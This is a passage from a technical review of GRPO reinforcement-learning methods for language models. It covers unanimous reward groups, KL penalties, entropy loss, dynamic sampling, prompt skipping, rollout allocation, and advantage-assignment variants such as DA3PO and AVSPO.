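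As a remedy, Ellis and colleagues tested restarting Adam's step counter whenever the objective changes. On ten Atari games, this raised the score of a standard game-playing method from 28.8% to 65.7% of human performance. It also improved PPO on Atari and on Craftax, a survival game. These agents are much smaller than language models and learn under different conditions, so language models may not benefit to the same extent.

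Another remedy is to set β₁ and β₂ equal, which prevents steps larger than η. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) cites reinforcement-learning studies in which bringing the two closer together reduced some failures. However, Ellis and colleagues found no significant difference between equal values and the defaults in their Craftax experiments.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* argues that oversized steps are unlikely for language models because about 99% of the gradient's entries are nonzero at every step. The gradient therefore never vanished entirely in the runs it covers, but a nonzero gradient can still be tiny, and the researchers didn't measure m/√v during training. It is still worth checking β₂ when training a weak model on very hard problems with small batches, but oversized Adam steps are unlikely to explain instability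 in runs with hundreds of prompts per step.

### When only the KL penalty is left

If a run uses a KL penalty, a unanimous group still affects the model. Let x be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Differentiating the penalty given earlier shows that it changes the parameters in the direction

−β(1 − x) × (the token's score)

If the policy has doubled a token's probability since the start of training, x is ½ and the weight on the score is −β/2. That is −0.02 with the β of 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used, and −0.0005 with DeepSeek's later value of 0.001. Advantages are usually around 1 in size, so the penalty on any one token is small by comparison. But every group contributes to the penalty, while only mixed groups contribute to the reward gradient, so when 60% of groups are unanimous, the penalty is 2.5 times as large relative to the reward gradient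 as it would be if all groups were mixed.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests the extreme case, in which a model's responses to a problem are all right or all wrong. The researchers sampled 512 responses to each problem from MATH with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and kept 190 problems that met this condition. A problem with a pass rate of 1% would have only a 0.6% chance of meeting it, so the model must have solved nearly all of these problems almost always or almost never. When they trained on these problems alone, with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, the advantages vanished. They conclude that the penalty dominated the updates and that such problems mainly hold the policy near the reference model.

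The experiment confirms that the reward signal disappears, but it shows little about how strongly the penalty pulls in an ordinary run. If the reference is the model that training started from, as is usual, the policy initially matches it, so x equals 1 for every token and the penalty's gradient is also zero. The pull matters more when a model has already learned something and the sampled answers to each remaining problem then all receive the same reward.

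Identical rewards within a group are common in long runs. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 steps of GRPO on MATH with groups of eight, and found identical rewards in 58.8% of them. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. They describe these steps as guided only by the KL penalty, which is accurate if each step contains a single group. In a larger batch, groups with mixed rewards would still supply a reward gradient.

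The model is likely to improve more slowly or lose some of what it learned, but its return towards the reference model limits the damage. This effect can't occur in runs without a KL penalty, such as those of *DAPO* and Li and colleagues, where a silent batch changes the model only through Adam's leftover momentum and, in AdamW, a slight shrinking of all parameters.

### Penalising many failures

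When successes are rare, most responses in a mixed group have negative advantages. Because probabilities add up to 1, lowering the probability of a failed response must raise the probability of other text, often text that the model hasn't sampled and the verifier hasn't checked.

The softmax determines how an update redistributes probability among tokens. Suppose a policy has three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the trainer adjusts their raw scores directly. An update of strength w changes the sampled token's raw score by w(1 − π) and every other token's by −wπ, where π is the probability of the token whose score is changing. The table shows single updates with w = +1 for a success and w = −1 for a failure, both much stronger than real updates. The last column gives the entropy, −Σ π log π, which is higher when the probability is more spread out.

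| Update | Common token | Middle token | Rare token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.36 |
| Reward the common token | 91.5% | 7.6% | 0.9% | 0.32 |
| Reward the rare token | 77.0% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 0.67 |
| Penalise the common token | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.40 |
| Penalise the rare token | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.19 |

Penalising a common token spreads probability over the alternatives, but penalising a rare one concentrates probability on the common token. A token of intermediate probability can lose half its probability this way, even though the model didn't sample it. If the common token usually leads to a wrong answer, the update makes that mistake more likely. When nearly every response fails, these shifts tend to cancel over many failures because the score (the gradient of a response's log-probability) averages zero over all the model's responses, but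 they may not cancel in a single batch.

GRPO also penalises correct reasoning. Yu and colleagues had a language model divide the responses to 500 MATH problems into steps and judge each step without being told whether the final answer was right. In the wrong responses, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and GRPO would penalise all of them. In the right responses, only 6.6% of the steps were wrong. A correct step that appears equally often in successful and failed responses isn't penalised on average, but when a group has only one success, the balance depends on whether that response contains the step.

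Sana and colleagues designed HPO to limit this damage. It shrinks negative advantages by the factor α, drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and divides each response's loss by the average response length in the batch instead of the response's own length. The automatic version sets α to the number of positive advantages divided by the number of negative ones, limited to between 0.4 and 1.

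For a problem with pass rate p and groups of G responses, the expected number of negative advantages for each positive one is

((1 − p)/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/(1 − p^(G−1))

With groups of eight, this ratio is 2.1 at a pass rate of 30%, 4.7 at 10% and 6.7 at 1%. It can't exceed 7, because a mixed group has at least one success. If all problems in a batch had the same pass rate, α would stay at its minimum of 0.4 whenever that rate was below about 26%. So the automatic rule adjusts α mainly once a model is fairly successful.

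On network fault diagnosis, the automatic version of HPO reached a reward of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for GRPO and 0.76 and 0.80 for the variants GSPO and SAPO. The change in length normalization alone doesn't explain the gain, since HPO with α = 1 did no better than GRPO. The results on Countdown are less consistent.

| Model and puzzle | HPO, 200 steps | GRPO, 200 steps | HPO, 1,000 steps | GRPO, 1,000 steps |
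|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, four numbers | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3B, three numbers | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3B, four numbers | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, three numbers | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, four numbers | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The Llama model learned faster with HPO, but its final performance was no better. Successes were rarest for the smallest model on the harder puzzles, so HPO should have helped most there. Instead, HPO was slightly behind GRPO at 200 steps and only slightly ahead at 1,000. Sana and colleagues show that smaller penalties can help, but not that they help more as successes become rarer.

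Removing the penalties is harmful, as the very short answers at α = 0 showed. The table of token probabilities shows that penalties on common wrong answers keep alternatives likely enough to be sampled. Without them, the model can settle on the first short answer that earns a reward. This evidence comes from one run on one task, and response length only roughly indicates variety.

Li and colleagues provide some indirect support for penalties. Their method masks unanimous groups and also sets a group's loss to zero whenever it is negative. Entropy stayed higher than under GRPO, which they attribute to keeping the updates that penalise below-average responses while limiting the others. But the rule could also preserve entropy just by making updates smaller. A group's loss starts at zero, because its advantages cancel, and becomes negative once the policy has moved towards that group's successes,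 so the rule stops further updates on groups that have already improved.

### Loss of entropy

A model loses entropy as it becomes more certain of each next token. In *DAPO*'s early runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. A model in that state has stopped exploring, so it is unlikely to find solutions it doesn't already produce.

Reinforcing a success can raise or lower entropy. In the table, rewarding the rare token nearly doubles entropy, while rewarding the common token reduces it. Reinforcing an unusual solution therefore makes the model's outputs more varied at first, then less varied as the solution becomes common.

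PPO's clipping favours entropy loss because it restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip removes its gradient, as *DAPO* explains. A token with probability 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Entropy stayed higher when *DAPO* raised the upper limit, which supports this account.

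Losing entropy could also lead to further loss. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time because it picks equally often between a sound method and a faulty one. Fewer than 1% of its groups of eight attempts will be all correct or all wrong. If the model commits to either method, every group will be, and the problem will stop giving a gradient. If it commits to the faulty method, training on that problem can no longer correct it. The trainer then has fewer problems to learn from and repeatedly reinforces successes on those that remain, which could reduce entropy further.

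Evidence supports some parts of this loop. DAPO's logs show entropy falling under reinforcement, and He and colleagues' temperature experiment suggests that more varied responses make unanimous groups rarer. It is less certain that unanimous groups in turn lower entropy. They have no reward gradient, so they could do so only indirectly, by concentrating training on the remaining problems.

Chen and colleagues found that, within the same GRPO runs, the share of unanimous groups rose while entropy fell at the tokens where the model was uncertain and training had changed its predictions. Entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong responses but fell faster in the wrong ones, so by the end the model was more certain at these tokens in wrong responses than in right ones.

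The fact that the two trends occur together doesn't show that one causes the other. A model that is mastering easy problems will also become more certain and produce more groups in which every response is correct. But mastery doesn't explain the fall in entropy on wrong responses, which fits the feedback loop better. A direct test would raise entropy in one of two otherwise identical runs, then compare the share of unanimous groups on problems that started with the same pass rate. The runs by Li and colleagues come close to this test because entropy differed between methods, but Li and colleagues don't report the share of unanimous groups.

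### Stalling, oscillation and collapse

Researchers call several different problems instability, and missing gradients don't explain all of them equally well.

A run stalls when its accuracy stops improving but doesn't get worse. Stalling is expected when most groups are unanimous, and a high share of all-wrong or all-right groups in the logs is good evidence of this cause. Hou's unlucky run, which had reached only 1.3% accuracy after 80 steps, is an example. A run oscillates when its accuracy repeatedly rises and falls. A small effective batch makes oscillation more likely, because the random part of each Adam step stays the same size while the systematic part shrinks. In that case, larger batches or a lower learning rate should help.

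Collapse is a lasting loss of ability that the model had before. It usually requires a gradient that points consistently in a bad direction, which rare successes can supply but unanimous groups can't. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports runs that each trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single problem. In one run, the problem was a hard geometry question, and the rewarded response stated the answer, 40, with no reasoning. Over 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell, so response length gave an early warning.

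Training on a single problem exaggerates the effect, since other problems would normally dilute it. The outcome also varied between hard problems, and training on some of them improved the model. But the example shows that a collapse can look like success in the training log, because the reward on a hard problem can rise while the model gets worse at everything else.

Some problems are hard only because the reference answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the question asks for the total cost. The correct total is $574, but the reference answer is 41, the cost for one day. The model therefore gets no reward for the correct answer and is rewarded only in the rare cases where it misreads the question.

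Training can also collapse for reasons unrelated to how often the model succeeds. DAPO reports that excluding responses cut off by the length limit made training much more stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. It also reports that averaging the loss within each response penalises long, repetitive text too weakly, so response length and entropy both grow unhealthily. POPE, covered in a later section, also reports uncontrolled entropy growth, along with interference between easy and hard problems.

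Out-of-date rollouts also destabilise training. Large systems often generate responses on separate machines, whose copy of the model lags behind the one being trained. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* allows lags of up to eight local training steps for Qwen models and four for a Llama model, the longest it found to be stable.

Even with no delay, the policy that generates the rollouts can differ from the one being updated. Training systems commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and rounding or implementation differences can make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The error accumulates over long responses. If both programs use the same parameters, the ratio of their probabilities should be 1 for every token before the first update, which is easy to check.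 If it isn't, the software needs fixing before anyone changes the rewards.

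## Filtering prompts and choosing how many responses to sample

The simplest remedies change only what the trainer samples, not the rewards or the GRPO formulas. The trainer can look for prompts that give mixed groups, or sample more responses to prompts that rarely do. *DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which takes the first approach and which later papers often use as their baseline.

### Dynamic sampling step by step

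One training step in DAPO goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of 512 prompts and samples 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. The verifier marks every response right or wrong.
3. The trainer discards every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong and puts the mixed groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer isn't full, the trainer returns to the first step with new prompts. The parameters haven't changed, so all the groups in the buffer come from the same policy.
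5. Once the buffer is full, the trainer computes the advantages and updates the policy.

If a share u of the groups is unanimous, filling the batch takes about 1/(1 − u) times as many prompts. That is 2.5 times as many when 60% of groups are unanimous, and five times as many at 80%.

DAPO has no KL penalty, so the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update. The filter therefore doesn't change how much each problem counts, on average, relative to the others. A hard prompt that gives a mixed group 8% of the time contributes only through those groups, with or without the filter. With the filter, the trainer keeps sampling prompts until each batch holds the same number of useful groups. It samples more prompts per step as unanimous groups become more common, so a comparison at an equal number of training steps gives dynamic sampling more data than GRPO.

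### How much it helps

The main evidence that dynamic sampling has a large benefit is an ablation in the DAPO paper (March 2025), a series of training runs that each added one more component. The runs used Qwen2.5-32B, and accuracy was measured on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Ignoring truncated responses raised this to 36%, a higher upper clipping limit to 38%, a graded penalty for overlong responses to 41%, and averaging the loss over tokens to 42%. Adding dynamic sampling last raised accuracy to 50%, the largest gain of the five.

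The eight points measure what dynamic sampling added once the other four changes were in place. Because the ablation used one fixed order, it can't isolate the effect of each component. Dynamic sampling might add more or less to plain GRPO, and some of the earlier gains might shrink if it were already there. The ablation also doesn't measure how much two runs with identical settings would differ. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points equal between two and three problems, and repeated attempts at those problems don't average out chance differences between training runs.

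Later comparisons found smaller gains. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with groups of four responses. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 45.3% with GRPO and 45.9% with DAPO, even though the filter had many groups to remove. At a pass rate of 10%, all four responses are wrong 66% of the time. Doubling GRPO's group size to eight helped slightly more, raising accuracy to 46.1%. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with the full DAPO method on seven benchmarks. DAPO scored 0.9 points higher with a four-billion-parameter model and 3.8 points higher with an eight-billion-parameter one.

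Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no gain from dynamic sampling when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. Lian suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only poor ones, the best of which then get positive advantages. That can't happen in DAPO as published, which keeps or discards a prompt's whole group, so either Lian's implementation was different or something else caused the result. This is only one small model and one puzzle, but together with the other comparisons it makes the eight-point gain a poor guide to the gain in other runs.

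### What the extra sampling costs

The DAPO paper argues that sampling the extra rollouts need not take much longer. If the system waits for the slowest response before each update, a few very long responses determine how long sampling takes, and machines that finish early could answer more prompts in the meantime. The paper also reports that the run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps.

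This argument works best if the trainer samples the extra prompts at the same time as the first ones. DAPO's published algorithm samples them in successive rounds, and each round has to wait for its own slowest response. The argument is also weaker when the length limit is much lower than DAPO's 20,480 tokens per response, because the longest responses are then closer in length to the rest and leave less idle time to fill.

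Other measurements show that the extra rollouts can add substantial compute. He and colleagues counted 1.8 times as many rollouts in their tests of AVSPO, a method covered in the next section, and Lian measured over 25% more time per step. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,000 steps with dynamic sampling and a 4,096-token context. The run took 178 hours, including 156 hours generating responses. When they avoided many of the useless rollouts, the whole run took 88 hours. Extra rollouts therefore add little time only when they run on machines that would otherwise be idle.

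### Skipping prompts before sampling them

The option that takes the least compute is to drop unanimous groups without replacing them, as *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* does with its mask. This needs no extra rollouts, but the smaller batch makes the gradient noisier. ScaleRL, the training recipe that Khatri and colleagues built from their experiments, also drops these groups without refilling the batch. It also removes a prompt from all later passes through the data once the pass rate on that prompt reaches 90%.

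Permanent removal saves rollouts on problems from which the model has little left to learn, but the decision can be wrong. If it were based on a single group of 16 responses, a prompt with a true pass rate of 80% would have a 14% chance of removal each time it came up. The trainer also can't detect whether the model later forgets how to solve a removed problem.

Zheng and colleagues' method, GRESO, skips prompts temporarily. They found that over 90% of the prompts that gave unanimous groups in one pass through the data had also done so in an earlier pass. This figure is weak evidence on its own, because each pass gives a prompt another chance to produce a unanimous group. But about 20% of the prompts that had previously given a unanimous group gave a mixed group again, which is a good reason not to discard them permanently.

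GRESO counts how many times in a row a prompt has most recently given a unanimous group. If that number is z, the probability of skipping the prompt is

1 − e^z

where e is an exploration probability between 0 and 1 (not the constant 2.718). With e = 0.5, a prompt with one unanimous group gets another chance half the time, and after three in a row it gets one an eighth of the time. A single mixed group resets z to zero. The trainer keeps separate values of e for all-right and all-wrong prompts, and raises or lowers each by one percentage point per step to hold the share of unanimous groups near a target. Zheng and colleagues set the targets at 8.3% for all-right groups and 16.7% for all-wrong ones, on the intuition that a model gains more from retrying hard problems as it improves.

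GRESO also samples fewer prompts when it refills a batch. If the batch is missing m groups and a share u of recent groups was unanimous, GRESO samples 1.25m/(1 − u) more prompts, up to the usual batch size. With 100 groups missing and u = 60%, that is about 313 prompts.

With the 7B model and one of two training sets, GRESO used 6.3 million rollouts to reach an average accuracy of 57.5%, while dynamic sampling used 13.1 million to reach 57.8%. Across three models and two training sets, the two methods' averages never differed by more than 0.6 points. Zheng and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, but they did so for both methods. Late in training of the 1.5B model, more than 70% of the prompts that GRESO sampled gave mixed groups, compared with about 20% under dynamic sampling. This is much better evidence than the 90% figure that a prompt's past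 results predict its future ones.

A rule based on past groups can't help on the first pass, when there is no history. *ThinkPrior* (2026) addresses this by estimating each prompt's difficulty before the model has produced any rollouts. Other methods train a predictor alongside the policy. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one to select prompts with intermediate predicted pass rates. Training with the predictor in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) performed comparably to dynamic sampling while using 31% to 34% as many rollouts.

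Skipping prompts based on predictions changes how much each problem counts, unlike dynamic sampling. If a hard prompt produces a mixed group one time in ten, skipping it will sometimes miss one of those groups.

### Why the middle band centres on 50%

Many developers go further and train only on prompts whose pass rate lies in a middle band. According to Xiong and colleagues, the developers of Qwen2.5-Math kept prompts that the model answered correctly between two and five times out of eight. The usual justification is the variance of the reward. For a reward of 1 or 0, the square of the reward equals the reward, so both have mean p and

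variance = p − p² = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½ and falls off equally on either side. It also appears in the exact gradient, ∇p = p(1 − p)(S₊ − S₋), where S₊ and S₋ are the average scores of right and wrong responses. If S₊ − S₋ has about the same length for every problem, the gradient is longest at a pass rate of 50%. A small step along the gradient raises p in proportion to the gradient's squared length, and therefore to p²(1 − p)². At a pass rate of 10%, the improvement is 13% of what it would be at 50%.

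That reasoning applies to the plain gradient of the pass rate. It is weaker for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group the same total of squared advantages. If that total measures the training signal, only the chance of getting a mixed group matters, and *ThinkPrior* uses this chance to select prompts. The chance is also highest at a 50% pass rate, but it changes little around that point. With groups of eight, it is at least about 90% for any pass rate between 25% and 75%. That range widens to between 13% and 87% with groups of 16, and to between 3.5% and 96.5% with groups of 64, so a sensible band of pass rates depends on the group size. But the total of squared advantages doesn't account for noise, and a group with a single success is noisier than an evenly split one.

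*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures a prompt's value by how much an update raises its pass rate, which it estimates as p(1 − p)². The toy policy with one parameter gives the same expression. A right response has score 1 − p, and a small change in the parameter changes the pass rate by p(1 − p) times as much, so reinforcing one right response raises the pass rate in proportion to p(1 − p)². The derivative of this expression is (1 − p)(1 − 3p), so the value peaks at p = ⅓ instead of ½. The peak is lower because the expression measures the gain from a success that has already occurred, without weighting it by the probability of getting one.

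Selecting prompts by pass rate also changes the training objective, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* shows. Suppose the trainer chooses prompts with probability proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and uses GRPO with very large groups. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weights the gradient of each pass rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This alone gives a problem with a 1% pass rate about five times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate. With the selection included, the weight becomes √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.1 at 1% and 0.5 at 50%, so the harder problem gets about a fifth of the weight of the easier one.

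### The price of a first success

Instead of looking for easier prompts, the trainer can sample hard ones more often. Let E be the average number of rollouts needed for a first success. The trainer always needs one rollout, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the trainer is back where it started. Hence

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

E = 1/p

A pass rate of 10% takes ten rollouts on average, and a pass rate of 1% takes a hundred. To get a mixed group, the trainer needs one response of each kind. After the first response, it waits for the other verdict, which takes 1/(1 − p) more rollouts if the first was right and 1/p if it was wrong. The average total is

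1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

as Li and colleagues also derive. At a pass rate of 50% this is 3, and at 1% it is 100. The number varies widely around the average. For a 90% chance of a mixed group at a pass rate of 1%, the trainer must plan for about 230 rollouts.

Sampling more responses can be worth the extra compute because a model can often solve problems for which a small group contains no correct response. Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of training problems on a single attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

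Whether hard prompts should get more rollouts depends on what the training is meant to maximize. Suppose the trainer multiplies each prompt's gradient by a weight w and has a fixed total of rollouts. If the noise from one rollout has variance proportional to p(1 − p), then n rollouts on a prompt contribute w²p(1 − p)/n to the total noise. The total is smallest when

n is proportional to w√(p(1 − p))

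If the aim is to maximize the average pass rate, w is 1 and most rollouts should go to prompts with pass rates near 50%. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% should get only a fifth as many rollouts as a 50% prompt. If the aim is to maximize the average of log p, w is 1/p and n is proportional to √((1 − p)/p), so the 1% prompt should get ten times as many rollouts as the 50% prompt. Xiong and colleagues derive both rules and point out that only an objective like the logarithm justifies sampling more responses to hard problems. The group-size law also favors more rollouts on hard problems, but for a different reason: they keep GRPO's average update from shrinking.

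### Two ways to share out rollouts

Reinforce-Ada, from Xiong and colleagues, has two forms. One estimates each prompt's pass rate p from past results and sets the number of rollouts in advance, in proportion to 1/√p. The other samples in rounds. After each round, the trainer stops sampling the prompts that have enough correct responses (or, in a second version, enough correct and enough incorrect ones) and continues with the rest up to a limit (32 in the experiments). It then trains on only four responses per prompt, half correct and half incorrect where possible, so the update takes no more compute than with ordinary groups of four. The baseline is the average reward of all the sampled responses.

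Many hard problems remain unsolved even at the limit of 32 responses. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from 4% with four responses to 28% with 32.

In runs of 600 steps with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the adaptive version, which collects both kinds of response, reached an average accuracy of 47.6%. GRPO reached 45.3% with four responses per prompt and 47.3% with 16. The adaptive version sampled only about 8 to 10 responses per prompt, but each step took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with four. On the 7B model, a step took 1.6 times as long and accuracy rose from 53.3% to 54.6%. Part of the gain over GRPO with four responses may therefore come from the extra computing time.

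The advantage grew when Xiong and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had solved once or twice in 16 attempts. For the 1.5B model, the lead over GRPO rose from 2.3 points to 3.6. However, both methods ended with lower accuracy than when they were trained on the broader set of problems. The adaptive version also needed more compute again late in training, because by then the model solved most problems and the trainer had to search for failures.

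*Knapsack RL* keeps the total number of rollouts fixed but divides them unevenly among prompts. It treats the division as a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The value of giving n rollouts to a prompt is the chance that they form a mixed group times p(1 − p)², where p is the prompt's pass rate in the previous epoch. A standard algorithm finds the best division within a second or two. Prompts that the model always solved get a minimum of about two rollouts, and those it never solved share the remainder.

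Prompts received eight rollouts on average, but some received as many as 93. The share of rollouts that gave a gradient rose by roughly 20% to 40%. On three models, average accuracy was 1.9 to 3.8 points higher than with equal groups. For a fourth, Li and colleagues report a gain of 2.7 points, but the gain calculated from their listed benchmark scores is only about 0.6. The total was fixed in rollouts, not tokens, and responses to hard problems are often longer, so the compute used may have risen somewhat.

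### The bias from stopping at the first success

Stopping as soon as a success appears makes problems look easier than they are. If the first success comes on attempt N, the observed success rate is 1/N. Its average over all possible N is

p ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

When the true pass rate is 50%, the observed rate, 1/N, averages 69%. At 10% it averages 26%, and at 1% it averages 4.7%. A trainer that used 1/N to judge difficulty would overestimate the model's ability by the largest factor on the hardest problems.

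The update still points in the right direction on average because, whatever the value of N, the one success is a fair sample of the model's right responses and the failures are a fair sample of its wrong ones. Stopping early does change how much weight the problem gets, and the change depends on whether the implementation divides by N. Under plain REINFORCE, adding up the rewarded scores weights ∇p by 1/p, as the log p objective does. Dividing that sum by N makes the weight ln(1/p)/(1 − p). The first weight is 50 times as large at a pass rate of 1% as at 50%, while the second is only 3.4 times as large.

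GRPO's formula adds noise when sampling stops at the first success. A single success among N responses gets an advantage of √(N − 1), which is almost 10 after a hundred attempts, so one response, possibly a lucky one, has a very large influence on the update. If the first attempt succeeds, the group has only one response and gives no gradient.

The trainer can avoid the bias by sampling until it has K successes, with K at least 2, and estimating the pass rate as (K − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of responses sampled. This estimate is unbiased. The trainer can also set the number of rollouts in advance from earlier results, as in *Knapsack RL*, so that the number doesn't depend on when a success occurs. When responses run in parallel, stopping at the first success to finish tends to select short solutions. Sampling in complete rounds, as Reinforce-Ada does, avoids this.

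### Whether filtering amplifies failures

In August 2026, Gan and colleagues raised a different objection to dynamic sampling. They argue that it amplifies the penalty on wrong responses to hard prompts and so teaches the model to avoid its failures instead of learning from its rare successes. They prove that, among the groups that survive the filter, the average advantage of a right response is larger by a factor of

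1/(1 − p^(G−1))

and that of a wrong response by a factor of

1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

With groups of eight and a pass rate of 10%, the first factor is almost exactly 1 and the second is 1.92.

The formulas are correct, but they don't show that the filter strengthens any penalty. A wrong response has zero advantage when the other G − 1 responses in its group are also wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(G−1). The filter removes these zeros from the average over wrong responses, so the average penalty is larger even though no response's advantage has changed.

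At a pass rate of 10%, 100 groups of eight responses contain about 720 wrong responses, of which 344 are in all-wrong groups and 376 in mixed ones. Discarding the all-wrong groups spreads the same total penalty over 376 wrong responses instead of 720, so the average penalty per wrong response is 1.92 times as large. Within each mixed group, the positive and negative advantages still balance. If the trainer now averages the loss over fewer groups, it enlarges both equally.

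DAPO's loss gives every token the same weight, so if wrong responses are longer than right ones, they get more total weight. This would happen even without the filter.

Gan and colleagues' remedy, DA3PO, doubles the advantages of correct responses when fewer than half of a group's responses are correct. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage rises from +2.65 to +5.29, while the advantages of the seven incorrect responses still total −2.65. The advantages no longer cancel out, which creates a net push towards the correct response. Sana and colleagues' HPO similarly reaches the same ratio of rewards to penalties when it halves the penalties.

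| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | GRPO | DAPO | DA3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.7% | 41.5% | 46.9% |

The gains of about five points over DAPO are large, but they don't confirm the explanation. The experiments used groups of 16, for which the second factor is 1.26 at a pass rate of 10% and 1.005 at 30%. Doubling the advantage at both pass rates does far more than cancel those factors. The gains more likely come from DA3PO weighting hard problems and rare successes more heavily, which could also help without dynamic sampling. Adding the same doubling to plain GRPO would test this. Multiplying by 2.5 instead of 2 lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points on the smaller model and 2.4 on the larger.

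Gan and colleagues also report results from the best checkpoint of each 200-step run, and they used AIME 2024 to track progress during training. Since AIME 2024 is one of the seven benchmarks, the scores on it are probably somewhat too high for every method. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because DA3PO stayed ahead of the other methods on AIME 2024 throughout training and led on the other six benchmarks.

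### The problems that filtering leaves out

Filtering discards both the problems that the model has mastered and those it has not yet learned. Li and colleagues object to it for this reason, and Xiong and colleagues argue that it biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. But GRPO also learns nothing from an all-wrong group, so dynamic sampling is no worse in this respect. Xiong and colleagues' own test supports this. On 984 problems that the base model had failed in all of 16 attempts, accuracy after training was 34.1% with GRPO, 34.9% with DAPO and 36.7% with Reinforce-Ada. Skipping prompts in advance is riskier, because it can also lose the rare mixed groups that hard problems would have produced.

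The filter makes the gap easier to overlook, since it fills every batch with mixed groups however many problems remain unsolved. In Li and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model still failed every attempt on 3,793 of 17,917 training problems after 1,000 steps of GRPO. Uneven budgets reduced this to 3,596, still a fifth of the training set. The model had solved 577 of those at least once during training, so more rollouts might have helped with them. It had never produced a correct answer to learn from for the other 3,019. At a pass rate of one in 10,000, a first success would take 10,000 rollouts on average, and at a pass rate of zero no budget is large enough. These problems need help from outside the policy, such as rollouts that start from part of a known solution.

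## Assigning advantages to unanimous groups

Filtering discards many responses that the trainer has already sampled. In a GRPO run described in *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), nearly 45% of groups of 16 responses were all wrong early in training, and about 35% were all wrong at the end. Several methods keep unanimous groups and give their responses a nonzero advantage without changing the verifier. The verifier's verdict determines the sign of the advantage, so training makes right responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. The methods differ mainly in how they set the advantage's magnitude.

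### Invented rewards

AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization), from He and colleagues, adds invented reward values to a unanimous group when it calculates the mean and standard deviation. These values don't belong to any responses, so they add no terms of their own to the gradient, and only the real responses get advantages. The calculation adds about 3 milliseconds to a 28-second training step.

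The number of invented values, K, is G√ACR rounded up, where ACR is the Advantage Collapse Rate, the share of unanimous groups in the batch. Take an all-wrong group of eight in a batch with an ACR of 0.4. Since 8 × √0.4 is 5.06, K is 6. For an all-wrong group, AVSPO spaces the values evenly up to an anchor of 0.1, which gives 0.017, 0.033, 0.050, 0.067, 0.083 and 0.100. These add up to 0.35. Together with the eight real zeros,

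mean = 0.35/14 = 0.025

std = 0.0344

A = (0 − 0.025)/0.0344 = −0.73

Each of the eight responses therefore gets an advantage of −0.73. The size of the anchor makes no difference, because an anchor of 1 would multiply both the mean and the standard deviation by ten, and the advantage would still be −0.73 (apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator).

For an all-right group, the six values are 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7. They are evenly spaced below the real rewards of 1, just as the earlier values were above 0, so the advantage is +0.73. In effect, AVSPO chooses one advantage magnitude for all unanimous groups in a batch. With groups of eight, that magnitude ranges from 0.35 when K is 1 to 0.81 when K is 8.

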